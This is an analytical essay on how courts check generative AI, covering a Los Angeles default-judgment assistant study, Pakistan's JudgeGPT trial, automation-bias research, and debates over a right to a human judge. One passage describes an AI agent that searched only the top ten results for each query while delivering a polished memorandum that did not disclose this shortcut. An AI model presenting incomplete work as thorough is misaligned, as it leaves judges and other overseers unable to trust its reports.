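The study that comes closest to showing how a court checks generative AI is from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. It concerns default judgments, which a court can grant when the defendant never responds. Many of the claimants are companies that buy unpaid consumer debts. Defendants respond in 6 percent of the court's debt collection cases, so usually nobody is there to point out an error.

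The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and research attorneys spend an average of four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Four percent had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller sum, and 32 percent needed amended papers before judgment was granted.

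The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and gave each student 12 cases. This produced 204 case reviews in each group.

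| Result | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a requirement | About 88% | About 94% |
| Average time on a requirement | About 49 seconds | About 37 seconds |
| Defects that should have barred judgment, caught | 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Requests for too much money, caught | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Defects in the debtor's address, caught | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

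The assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time, and students using it did slightly better on six of the seven requirements. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. This shows automation bias, but the benefit of correct advice outweighed it.

The average combines gains for debt buyers with gains for debtors. When students checked the date of the last payment, which determines whether a claim is too old, errors fell with the assistant from about 45 to 24 in 204 reviews. Nearly all the avoided errors were rejections of valid claims, so this improvement helps debt buyers. Debtors gained most from the check on excessive requests, because students with the assistant caught six more of them.

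Court staff might show a different pattern, because they tend to err toward accepting requests. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects serious enough to bar judgment. The students also had ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, and worked for one session. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which should show whether people check less carefully once they are used to the tool.

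Even a good result there would not show how judges handle drafted reasons. A judge can check whether a complaint gives the date of the last payment by looking at a particular page, but cannot assess a witness's credibility that way.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A much larger trial has given generative AI to sitting judges. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that draws on 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, into three groups:

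- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 took the general course and did not get JudgeGPT.

Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent, and the rate of appeals fell slightly. The researchers also had GPT compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began, and it rated the later ones slightly better. Two Pakistani lawyers who repeated some of these comparisons agreed with GPT 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time.

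This is good evidence that a court system can introduce such a tool without obvious damage, but weaker evidence that the judges checked its output well. A party can appeal against an AI error only after noticing it, and many litigants can't afford an appeal. A reader who compares two opinions without the case files can't tell that one leaves out a decisive fact. The figures for cases and appeals also describe whole districts, so they don't show whether the heaviest users made more mistakes.

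### Annotators, pathologists and cadets

Researchers in other fields have measured checking more directly, by planting errors or by comparing answers with a known truth. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI." The researchers had written the figures and made some wrong. Workers caught 82 percent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and 77 percent of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31 percent of those that required understanding the reporting rules.

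Some of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 for the other workers. The summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the missed errors but not the higher accuracy. Workers who liked AI missed more errors than skeptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference.

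These workers earned £1.95 for the task and had no professional duty to get it right, so their catch rates are a poor guide to those of judges. The difference in catch rates between kinds of error is more likely to apply to judges too. A wrong date in a draft judgment resembles the typing mistakes, and a misapplied legal test resembles the errors that could only be spotted by someone who knew the rules.

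In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology professionals did a familiar task. They estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. With the AI, their estimates were closer to the truth on average. But laboratories also need to know whether the share is above 25 percent, the threshold for a genetic test. On that question, the experts followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and from a wrong answer to a right one in only 29.

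Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 cases as automation bias, a rate of about 7 percent. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some of those experts might have changed their answers anyway. The study also measured anchoring, used loosely to mean a pull toward the AI's estimate. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 in the final answer, against 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate. The weight of the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when experts had only ten seconds per image. More experienced experts relied on it less.

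People can also trust software too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias at 9 percent among members of the American public and 3.9 percent among West Point cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

Judges may do better than many of the people in these experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker, or absent, where experts worked on the kind of task they do in their jobs. Judges also have to give reasons, which lawyers may attack on appeal. But an annotator checks one figure and a pathologist checks one image, while an error in a draft judgment could involve anything in the file, including something the draft leaves out.

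### A thousand drafts

Better tools should produce fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Suppose judges review 1,000 AI drafts from each of two tools. The weaker tool makes an error in 10 percent of its drafts, and judges catch 80 percent of those errors, so they miss 20. The better tool makes an error in 2 percent of its drafts, and judges catch 30 percent of those errors, so they miss 14. These rates are invented, but the catch rates are close to those for the easiest and hardest errors in the annotation experiment.

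| Out of 1,000 drafts | Weaker tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the judges catch | 80 | 6 |
| Errors that reach the parties | 20 | 14 |
| Errors that would reach the parties if nobody checked | 100 | 20 |

The better tool leads to fewer wrong judgments, even though the judges using it miss most of its mistakes. Without review, it would lead to as many wrong judgments as the weaker tool does with careful review. On these figures, reviewing 1,000 of its drafts prevents six errors.

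Review could even increase the number of errors. Suppose judges also introduce an error into 1 percent of the correct drafts, as some judges do when they override a sound risk score. With the better tool, they would catch six errors but add about ten, raising the total from 20 without review to 24. With the weaker tool, judges who introduced errors at the same rate would add nine but remove 80.

*Morgan* entitles the parties to a decision from someone who has considered their case, so a court has reason to require review however accurate its tool is. That entitlement also makes the 30 percent figure more troubling, because a judge who misses seven errors in ten may not have considered the case closely enough to claim the decision as their own.

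The totals also don't show how serious the errors are or whom they affect. The weaker tool's 20 surviving errors could be wrong dates in procedural histories, while the better tool's 14 could be missed arguments that would have changed the result. If the better tool handles rambling submissions poorly, most of its errors will harm people without lawyers, who are the least able to spot them.

Court officials will not see these totals, but they can count corrections, and judges make six with the better tool. Anyone who assumed that judges catch every error would put that tool's error rate at 0.6 percent, less than a third of the true rate.

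The totals also do not show whether either tool performs better than judges working without AI. The Los Angeles audit shows that unaided review can be poor when staff have four minutes per case.

A judge's signature may reassure the public regardless of how many of the machine's errors the judge catches. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran experiments asking 7,651 people how fair they found decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who reviews an algorithm's recommendation. Perceived fairness is important for trust in courts, but it does not show how many errors the reviewer finds.

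### What might help

According to Minnesota Lawyer, Judge Xavier Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling after he has decided a case in an area of law he knows well. Deciding first keeps the draft from anchoring the outcome. On The Volokh Conspiracy, researchers who have run anchoring experiments on sitting judges similarly advise avoiding misleading numbers where possible and using guidelines or more meaningful comparisons instead.

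It is less clear how much deciding first protects a judge who remains willing to reconsider. The pathologists all made their own estimates first, and the AI still moved them almost halfway toward its own, though after two weeks they may have forgotten what they had written. The cadets also answered before seeing the advice, and it seldom led them into error, but they rejected a lot of good advice. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Deciding first also doesn't protect against a misleading AI summary that the judge has already read.

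Another remedy is to make the software show its sources. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, while checkable evidence made them less likely to. They also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. These findings give courts a good reason to prefer tools that direct judges to the relevant passages.

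The Los Angeles study doesn't show how much the quotations helped, because no group saw recommendations without them. Sources help more with finding facts than with reasoning about them. To check who owned a debt, students had to follow it through a chain of sales, and both groups caught only three of the six defects there.

A court could measure how often its judges catch errors by having staff insert mistakes into copies of drafts from closed cases, mix these with ordinary training exercises, and count how many mistakes the judges find. If judges catch 30 percent of the planted errors and correct six real ones in 1,000 live drafts, the court can estimate that those drafts contained about 20 errors (6 ÷ 0.3) and that the judges missed about 14. The estimate depends on planting realistic errors, because judges who catch every misspelled name may still miss a misapplied test. It also depends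 on planting enough of them. If judges catch 15 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17 to 43 percent.

Judges may dislike being tested, and court leaders would have to keep individual scores away from anyone who could use them to pressure a judge. Nobody has tried seeding in the court studies described here, but it is the only one of these remedies that would let a court find out whether the others work.

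The evidence for training is stronger. In Pakistan, judges trained specifically on JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who took the general course. They used it more for improving text and summarizing, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify. Some of that shift is welcome, although AI summaries can contain hidden errors of their own.

None of this helps a judge who has no time to check. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases took about 14 minutes on each, compared with four for court staff. An extra ten minutes on each of 30,000 requests a year would add up to about 5,000 hours, the work of roughly three full-time attorneys. The AI assistant saved the students about a minute and a half per case. A court could use that time to check more closely or to handle more cases, and a court with a backlog will probably choose to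 handle more cases.

Court leaders could limit the number of AI drafts a judge may approve in a day. They would not need to look into anyone's deliberations to set the limit. If a draft and its file take 20 minutes to read, a judge who signs 40 drafts in a day would need more than 13 hours to read them all.

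## Whether the limits hold as AI becomes more capable

If a court bans AI-drafted reasons because chatbots invent cases, the justification for the ban weakens as chatbots improve. That doesn't happen if the ban is based on the law giving the decision to the judge. Guidance documents often include both justifications, which makes it hard to tell which limits will last.

### Which reasons depend on AI's defects

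In October 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary said that "the current public AI chatbots" do not analyze the law convincingly. This remark describes a flaw in current products, so it will no longer apply if they improve enough to correct it. It appears under the heading "Tasks not recommended" and is not a prohibition.

CFJC Today reports that Quebec's courts describe judging as "an intrinsically human function" that involves deliberation, respect for dignity and moral responsibility. This is a claim about what judging is, so no test result could refute it, and the courts have no evidence to offer someone who disagrees.

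| Reason for a limit | Does it weaken as AI improves? |
|---|---|
| AI invents cases and quotations | Yes |
| AI's legal analysis is unconvincing | Yes |
| Nobody can tell how the software reached its answer | Possibly, if researchers learn to trace it |
| The law gives the power to decide to a judge | No, though lawmakers can change the law |
| Software cannot answer for a decision | No |
| A party is entitled to a person's judgment | No |
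| Judges who stop deciding lose the skill | No, and it may get stronger, because judges will lean more on a better tool |

Public confidence fits neither group well, because public opinion may change faster or slower than the technology. In the footnote about Judge Rodriguez, Judge Edith Jones added that the public must not perceive that federal judges outsource their work, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. In his speech *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026), the head of civil justice in England and Wales, thought younger people were much less hostile than lawyers to decisions by machine, but he cited no survey.

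### What AI can do with legal questions in 2026

AI's legal analysis has improved a great deal since the English judiciary made its remark. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that the best model scored nearly 89 percent on LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. It also describes *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), a study in which contract law professors compared answers to common hypothetical cases without knowing who had written them. The professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's in about 75 percent of comparisons. They rated 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40 percent of one professor's answers. AI analysis is no longer unconvincing, at least for textbook problems in contract law.

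AI can also find things that people miss. A 2010 dissent by Justice Stephen Breyer included a 43-page survey of federal offices whose heads the president could remove only for cause. STARA, a tool that Stanford's RegLab built for searching statutes, repeated the survey in less than an hour. It found 93 percent of the relevant officials and at least eight more who plausibly met Breyer's criteria. One was the director of a housing finance agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later.

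The remaining errors should worry judges. Ho and Martin gave a model questions from the oral argument in a case about TikTok. One question misstated a precedent, and the model accepted the misstatement and reasoned from it. A judge who misremembers a case could therefore receive an excellent argument based on the mistake.

Thorough reasoning is not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Across 60 answers that people scored, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the model predicted the outcome correctly. The researchers also had AI models grade the answers. GPT-5.5 came closest to the human scores, but its correlation with them was only 0.33. A court that used one model to check another's reasoning would therefore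 have little idea how reliable the check was.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that models agree with each other more than people do on questions of legal interpretation. It also recalculated an earlier study of ordinary meaning, in which three models were no closer to the average human answer than a typical person was. The models' answers were on average about 20 to 24 percentage points away from it, while a typical person's were 21 to 23 points away. If a judge asks three chatbots what "landscaping" means and gets the same reply from each, that is weaker confirmation than the same reply from three people.

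### Posner and Saran's war crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of AI with judges predates these models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers used four versions of the case, varying whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

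| Who decided | Did precedent affect the result? | Did sympathy affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strongly | No |
| Law students | Much as for GPT-4o | Much as for GPT-4o |
| Federal judges | The opposite pattern to GPT-4o | Yes |

Posner and Saran tried and failed to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by rewording their instructions. The 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight per version, so a few different votes could have noticeably changed the human pattern. Running GPT-4o many times does not solve this, because it only measures one model more precisely.

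In a later experiment, judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

Posner and Saran don't think the AI judged better than the human judges. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes with some amusement, they argue that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from a rule when it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so anyone who wouldn't prefer students to professional judges should conclude that GPT-4o is the worse judge.

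The argument from students is weak because it depends on the difference between judges and students being wisdom, and experience brings bad habits as well as good ones. In Englich's experiments, experienced judges were more confident than novices but just as easily swayed by a random number.

The argument about bad outcomes is better, but its force depends on which court is deciding. In UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* (2026), the law professor Lyria Bennett Moses gives the example of *Mabo*, in which Australian judges rethought how the law dealt with colonial settlement. A system that applied the law as it stood would have decided the case the other way, and in her view Australia would be worse off. But the country's highest court decided *Mabo*, and that court may change the law. The judge in the leaking roof case has to follow binding precedent even if the homeowner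 is charming and the builder is rude. GPT-4o's strictness is mostly a merit for that judge, but it is a defect in a court that can overrule precedent, or wherever the law gives judges discretion, as it usually does in sentencing.

### Pressures on lists of permitted tasks

Most courts apply their limits through task rules, which list what judges may and may not ask AI to do. These rules are written as if a judge gives the software one task at a time. Ho and Martin gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a single assignment about a federal agency that had withdrawn its environmental regulations. The model worked as an agent, planning and carrying out the steps itself. In 18 minutes, it found a docket with 88,800 public comments, devised a search, went through about 1,200 pages, extracted quotations and wrote a memorandum. Most lists of permitted uses include searching and summarizing. But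 Ho and Martin also asked whether the agency had answered the objections adequately, the sort of question a court would have to decide.

The agent had looked at only the top ten results of each search. Ho and Martin found this by examining the agent's steps, but a judge who read only the polished memorandum would not have known.

A defender of task rules can reply that a request is forbidden if any part of it is. The judge may then ask the agent to collect the comments but must stop it there. Courts can try to build that stopping point into their own tools, as Quebec's Superior Court did by configuring the agents in its temporary pilot, which ended in March 2026, to decline certain requests. The reply is logically sound, but applying the rule sacrifices much of what makes an agent useful. Someone must also read a log of the agent's searches, since even collecting comments involves choosing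 which ones to leave out.

Rare errors create a different problem for the rules. As the earlier calculation with 1,000 drafts showed, judges who check a better tool may correct very little. If a tool makes a serious error in one draft in 500 and a judge reviews ten drafts a day, the judge will receive a draft with a serious error about once every ten weeks. It is hard to read the 300th sound draft as carefully as the first, and a judge who reads less carefully may miss an error and never find out.

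*Morgan* gives the best answer, which is that the parties are owed a judge's consideration even if the draft is flawless. Lord Briggs (2026), a serving UK Supreme Court judge, raises a difficulty in his speech *AI and Civil Justice* by asking how good it would be for judges' skills if they became reviewers rather than initiators. Someone who has spent ten years approving drafts may be unable to consider a case properly even with plenty of time. A court that relies on review therefore has to make sure its judges still decide some cases from scratch.

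Refusing an accurate tool also harms litigants. Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, summarizes Zoe McCallum's case for AI judges: they know the whole law, the time of day doesn't affect them, and they are less biased than people. The point about time of day is weaker than it sounds, because *Generative Gap Filling* cites research that attributes much of the well-known effect of meal breaks on rulings to the order in which cases came up. But other evidence suggests that results depend on the judge. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple decision models to individual judges' rulings, tested them on other judges, and found that most of the judges were not consistent with one another.

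Delay is another problem. Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium claims from people without lawyers, because a chatbot can draft a claim in seconds, far less time than a judge needs to read it. The civil courts of England and Wales used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, which could have paid for more judges, but it disappeared in the pandemic.

Courts can reply that litigants are not choosing between AI and an unaided judge, since judges may already use AI for summaries and administration, though Briggs thinks such help will not raise productivity nearly enough. A stronger reply is that nobody has shown AI to be more accurate at most of what judges decide. LegalBench scores AI against known answers, which do not exist for a dispute between two honest witnesses. The case for using AI is strongest where an answer can be checked, as with the requirements for default judgment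 in Los Angeles, and much weaker for credibility and discretion. Where answers can be checked, a court that refuses a better tool should have to explain why.

Downes replies to McCallum that people sense countless variations in a case without being able to name them, and that AI systems are "still toys in comparison" with the brain. This defense of human judging depends on AI being less capable than people, so it could become outdated like the English remark about chatbots.

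### Is there a right to a human judge?

Bennett Moses sorts objections to AI judges by whether they concern outputs, outcomes or processes. Outputs are the decisions, which may be wrong or badly written, or may keep the law tied to precedent. Outcomes are the effects on people and institutions. For example, the public may lose trust, judges may lose their skills, and rulings that each look plausible may be skewed as a group. Better AI can remove many of the objections to outputs and some of those to outcomes.

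Her objection about process would apply even to perfect decisions. Under the rule of law, she argues, the judge "could, in principle, be in the dock as well." A judge who interprets the law on theft is also bound by it, while sending software to jail would be meaningless. Judicial immunity doesn't defeat this argument, because it only stops people from suing judges over their rulings, and judges still live under the same law as the parties. The argument is serious in criminal law but has less force in a dispute over an invoice, where many people would happily give up this kind of equality for a quick answer.

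Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, because the prediction would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. It is disputed whether current models do only this, so the argument depends more on the technology than it first appears to. A related proposal bases the limit on the duty to give reasons, the subject of Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). Posner observed in his lecture that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But he also said that judges' published reasons differ from how they actually decide, so this gap does not separate people from software very clearly.

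Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warned in 2019 that AI adjudication would move courts away from equitable justice, which leaves room for discretion, and toward codified justice, which favors standard answers. GPT-4o's behavior in the war crimes appeal roughly matches their prediction.

By contrast, the law professor Aziz Huq argued in 2020 that the usual justifications do not support a general right to a human decision. These include accuracy and people's interest in taking part and being given reasons. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. This would suit a litigant who mainly wants the correct result, but it does not address Bennett Moses's argument about process.

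Vos offers a narrower justification. He argues that a government may use AI to calculate someone's pension because the person can challenge the result in court. But the court is the last chance to assert a right, so a person has to be there to hear the challenge. He also points out that people need time to understand and accept a decision, and may need other people's help to do so.

This argument supports a right to a human judge at the end of the process, but not necessarily at the beginning. AI could decide first, provided that either side could then go to a judge. But many people who lose will not go further, because they lack the money or the confidence. A judge who has only the AI's findings to review would also face the problem that Justice Marshall identified in *Raddatz*, where a judge had to choose which witness to believe from a transcript alone. The right would be worth much more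 if it were cheap to request a judge and the judge decided the case afresh.

Existing law favours a human judge but does not clearly require one. In a June speech, *AI in Arbitration*, Vos (2026) doubts that a machine can be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6 of the European Convention, though he acknowledges that others disagree. In any case, he thinks the right to a human decision is so deeply rooted in the British constitution that only legislation could change it. Briggs calls the choice a "democratic question" for the public, not judges, to decide. Judges' obvious interest in the answer is a good reason to agree with him.

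### Alternatives to lists of tasks

| Alternative | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Effect rule | Covers an agent that does several tasks at once | The judge may not know what effect the output had |
| Deciding first | Keeps the first judgment human, however good the tool | Gives up much of the time saved |
| Limits by class of case | Lets courts use AI where mistakes do least harm | A small claim can matter greatly to a poor litigant |
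| Regular review | Removes warnings that are out of date | Cannot settle reasons unrelated to capability |

Effect rules work best for AI agents because they apply the same way however many steps the software took. But a judge may still not know how an excellent analysis affected the decision.

Deciding first helps with that problem. A rule could require every judge to record a provisional outcome and the main reason for it before opening any AI output on the merits. The rule would not need revision when a new model came out. It suits cases that require judgment but little reading. In a simple case with a long file, the judge would have done most of the work before the software could help.

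In its position statement of October 2026, the English Courts and Tribunals Judiciary already outlines how it regularly reviews its approach. A review would be more useful if the court stated in advance what evidence would change a rule. For instance, the English remark about analysis could have an expiry date, after which the judiciary would have to test current models and renew or delete the remark. Ho and Martin propose a secure "playground" in which judges could compare models under contracts that protect their data, beginning with public records. Stanford runs such a playground for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers and a few other staff.

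A change of model should prompt a review. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a language model is now an exercise of legal judgment. *Generative Gap Filling* found convergence among models, which suggests that the choice may often matter less than Rizner claims. A court could check whether the change matters by running the old and new models on the same closed cases.

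Bennett Moses would offer courts questions instead of rules. The questions in a guide she helped write include what problem the AI solves, whether its use is authorized, and whether the case involves high stakes, vulnerable people or strong emotions. These are good questions for a court choosing a system, but they are less help to a judge deciding whether to upload a witness statement, who needs something closer to a yes or a no.

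### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In the association's construction disputes, the software evaluates the merits and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. Quebec's effect rule would forbid this in a court, because the software assesses the evidence and formulates the reasons. This process would also break a rule that the person must decide first. The association could easily fix that second problem by having the arbitrator record a provisional result before opening the draft, but the arbitrator would then have to read the file first, and the service would cost more.

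The AI arbitrator does much better under a limit by class of case, because there are no witnesses to assess and the parties have agreed to the procedure. They also know they are getting software, whereas the parties in *ARIHQ* had chosen a particular person and, the court found, probably got software instead. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who works on the project, used to review complaints that lower court judges had overlooked important evidence. An AI arbitrator would also make mistakes, but not because of an excessive caseload.

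Vos expects some parties to drop the human reviewer eventually because it is cheaper, and he isn't unduly worried, because parties are free to choose how to settle their disputes. He is more concerned about what happens when an award goes wrong. In England a losing party could allege a serious irregularity, or resist enforcement on grounds of public policy. Neither route is designed for an award that is wrong but was reached by the agreed procedure, so the parties' consent probably has to cover the risk of error too. A homeowner who signs a builder's standard contract with an AI arbitration clause on the last page probably can't judge that risk the way a construction company that uses the service every month can.

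### Small claims in England

English judges have so far discussed decisions by AI in speeches, and the judiciary's official position is that AI will support judges and not replace them. Vos thinks machines will inevitably decide many routine cases, at first only where the parties agree. He expects parties to agree automatically once people see how much quicker and cheaper the machine is. His main example is compensation for personal injury, which he regards as largely an algorithmic exercise once the software has every relevant recent award. A French group, Le Club des Juristes, has also recommended considering AI for such claims.

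Briggs would draw the line according to what is at risk. He guesses that the average taxpayer might let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a person to decide anything that threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival. He bases this guess on discussions during a review of the civil courts ten years ago. Vos also cites eBay, saying that some 60 million people a year accept its rulings on their disputes and that he very much doubts humans make them.

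The value of a claim is a poor guide to what is at risk. A £900 judgment is a nuisance to a company but may cost a tenant the month's rent. Several small judgments can lead to bankruptcy, which Briggs lists among the matters people would want a human judge to decide. A limit by class of case should therefore depend on the type of claim and the position of the parties as well as the amount.

Consent is a better safeguard than a financial limit, but its value depends on the alternative. If a claimant can have an AI decision today or a judge in eighteen months, agreeing to the AI doesn't show much of a preference for it. Vos says that people should give up a human decision only with fully informed consent and after Parliament has legislated. Requiring consent would also exclude many of the cases in which AI could save the most time, because most defendants in debt cases like those in Los Angeles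 never respond and so never agree to let software decide.

Injury compensation is a more promising place to start when the defendant has accepted responsibility and both sides have lawyers. Even there, the software can only be as good as judges' recent awards. If it took over most of the work, those awards would become scarce and out of date, and its figures would stop reflecting changes in treatment or in what judges think an injury deserves. A court could send one case in twenty, chosen at random, to a judge who had not seen the software's figure. The judge's award would bind the parties and could help update the software. Each year, the court could publish how much the judges' awards differed from the software's figures.
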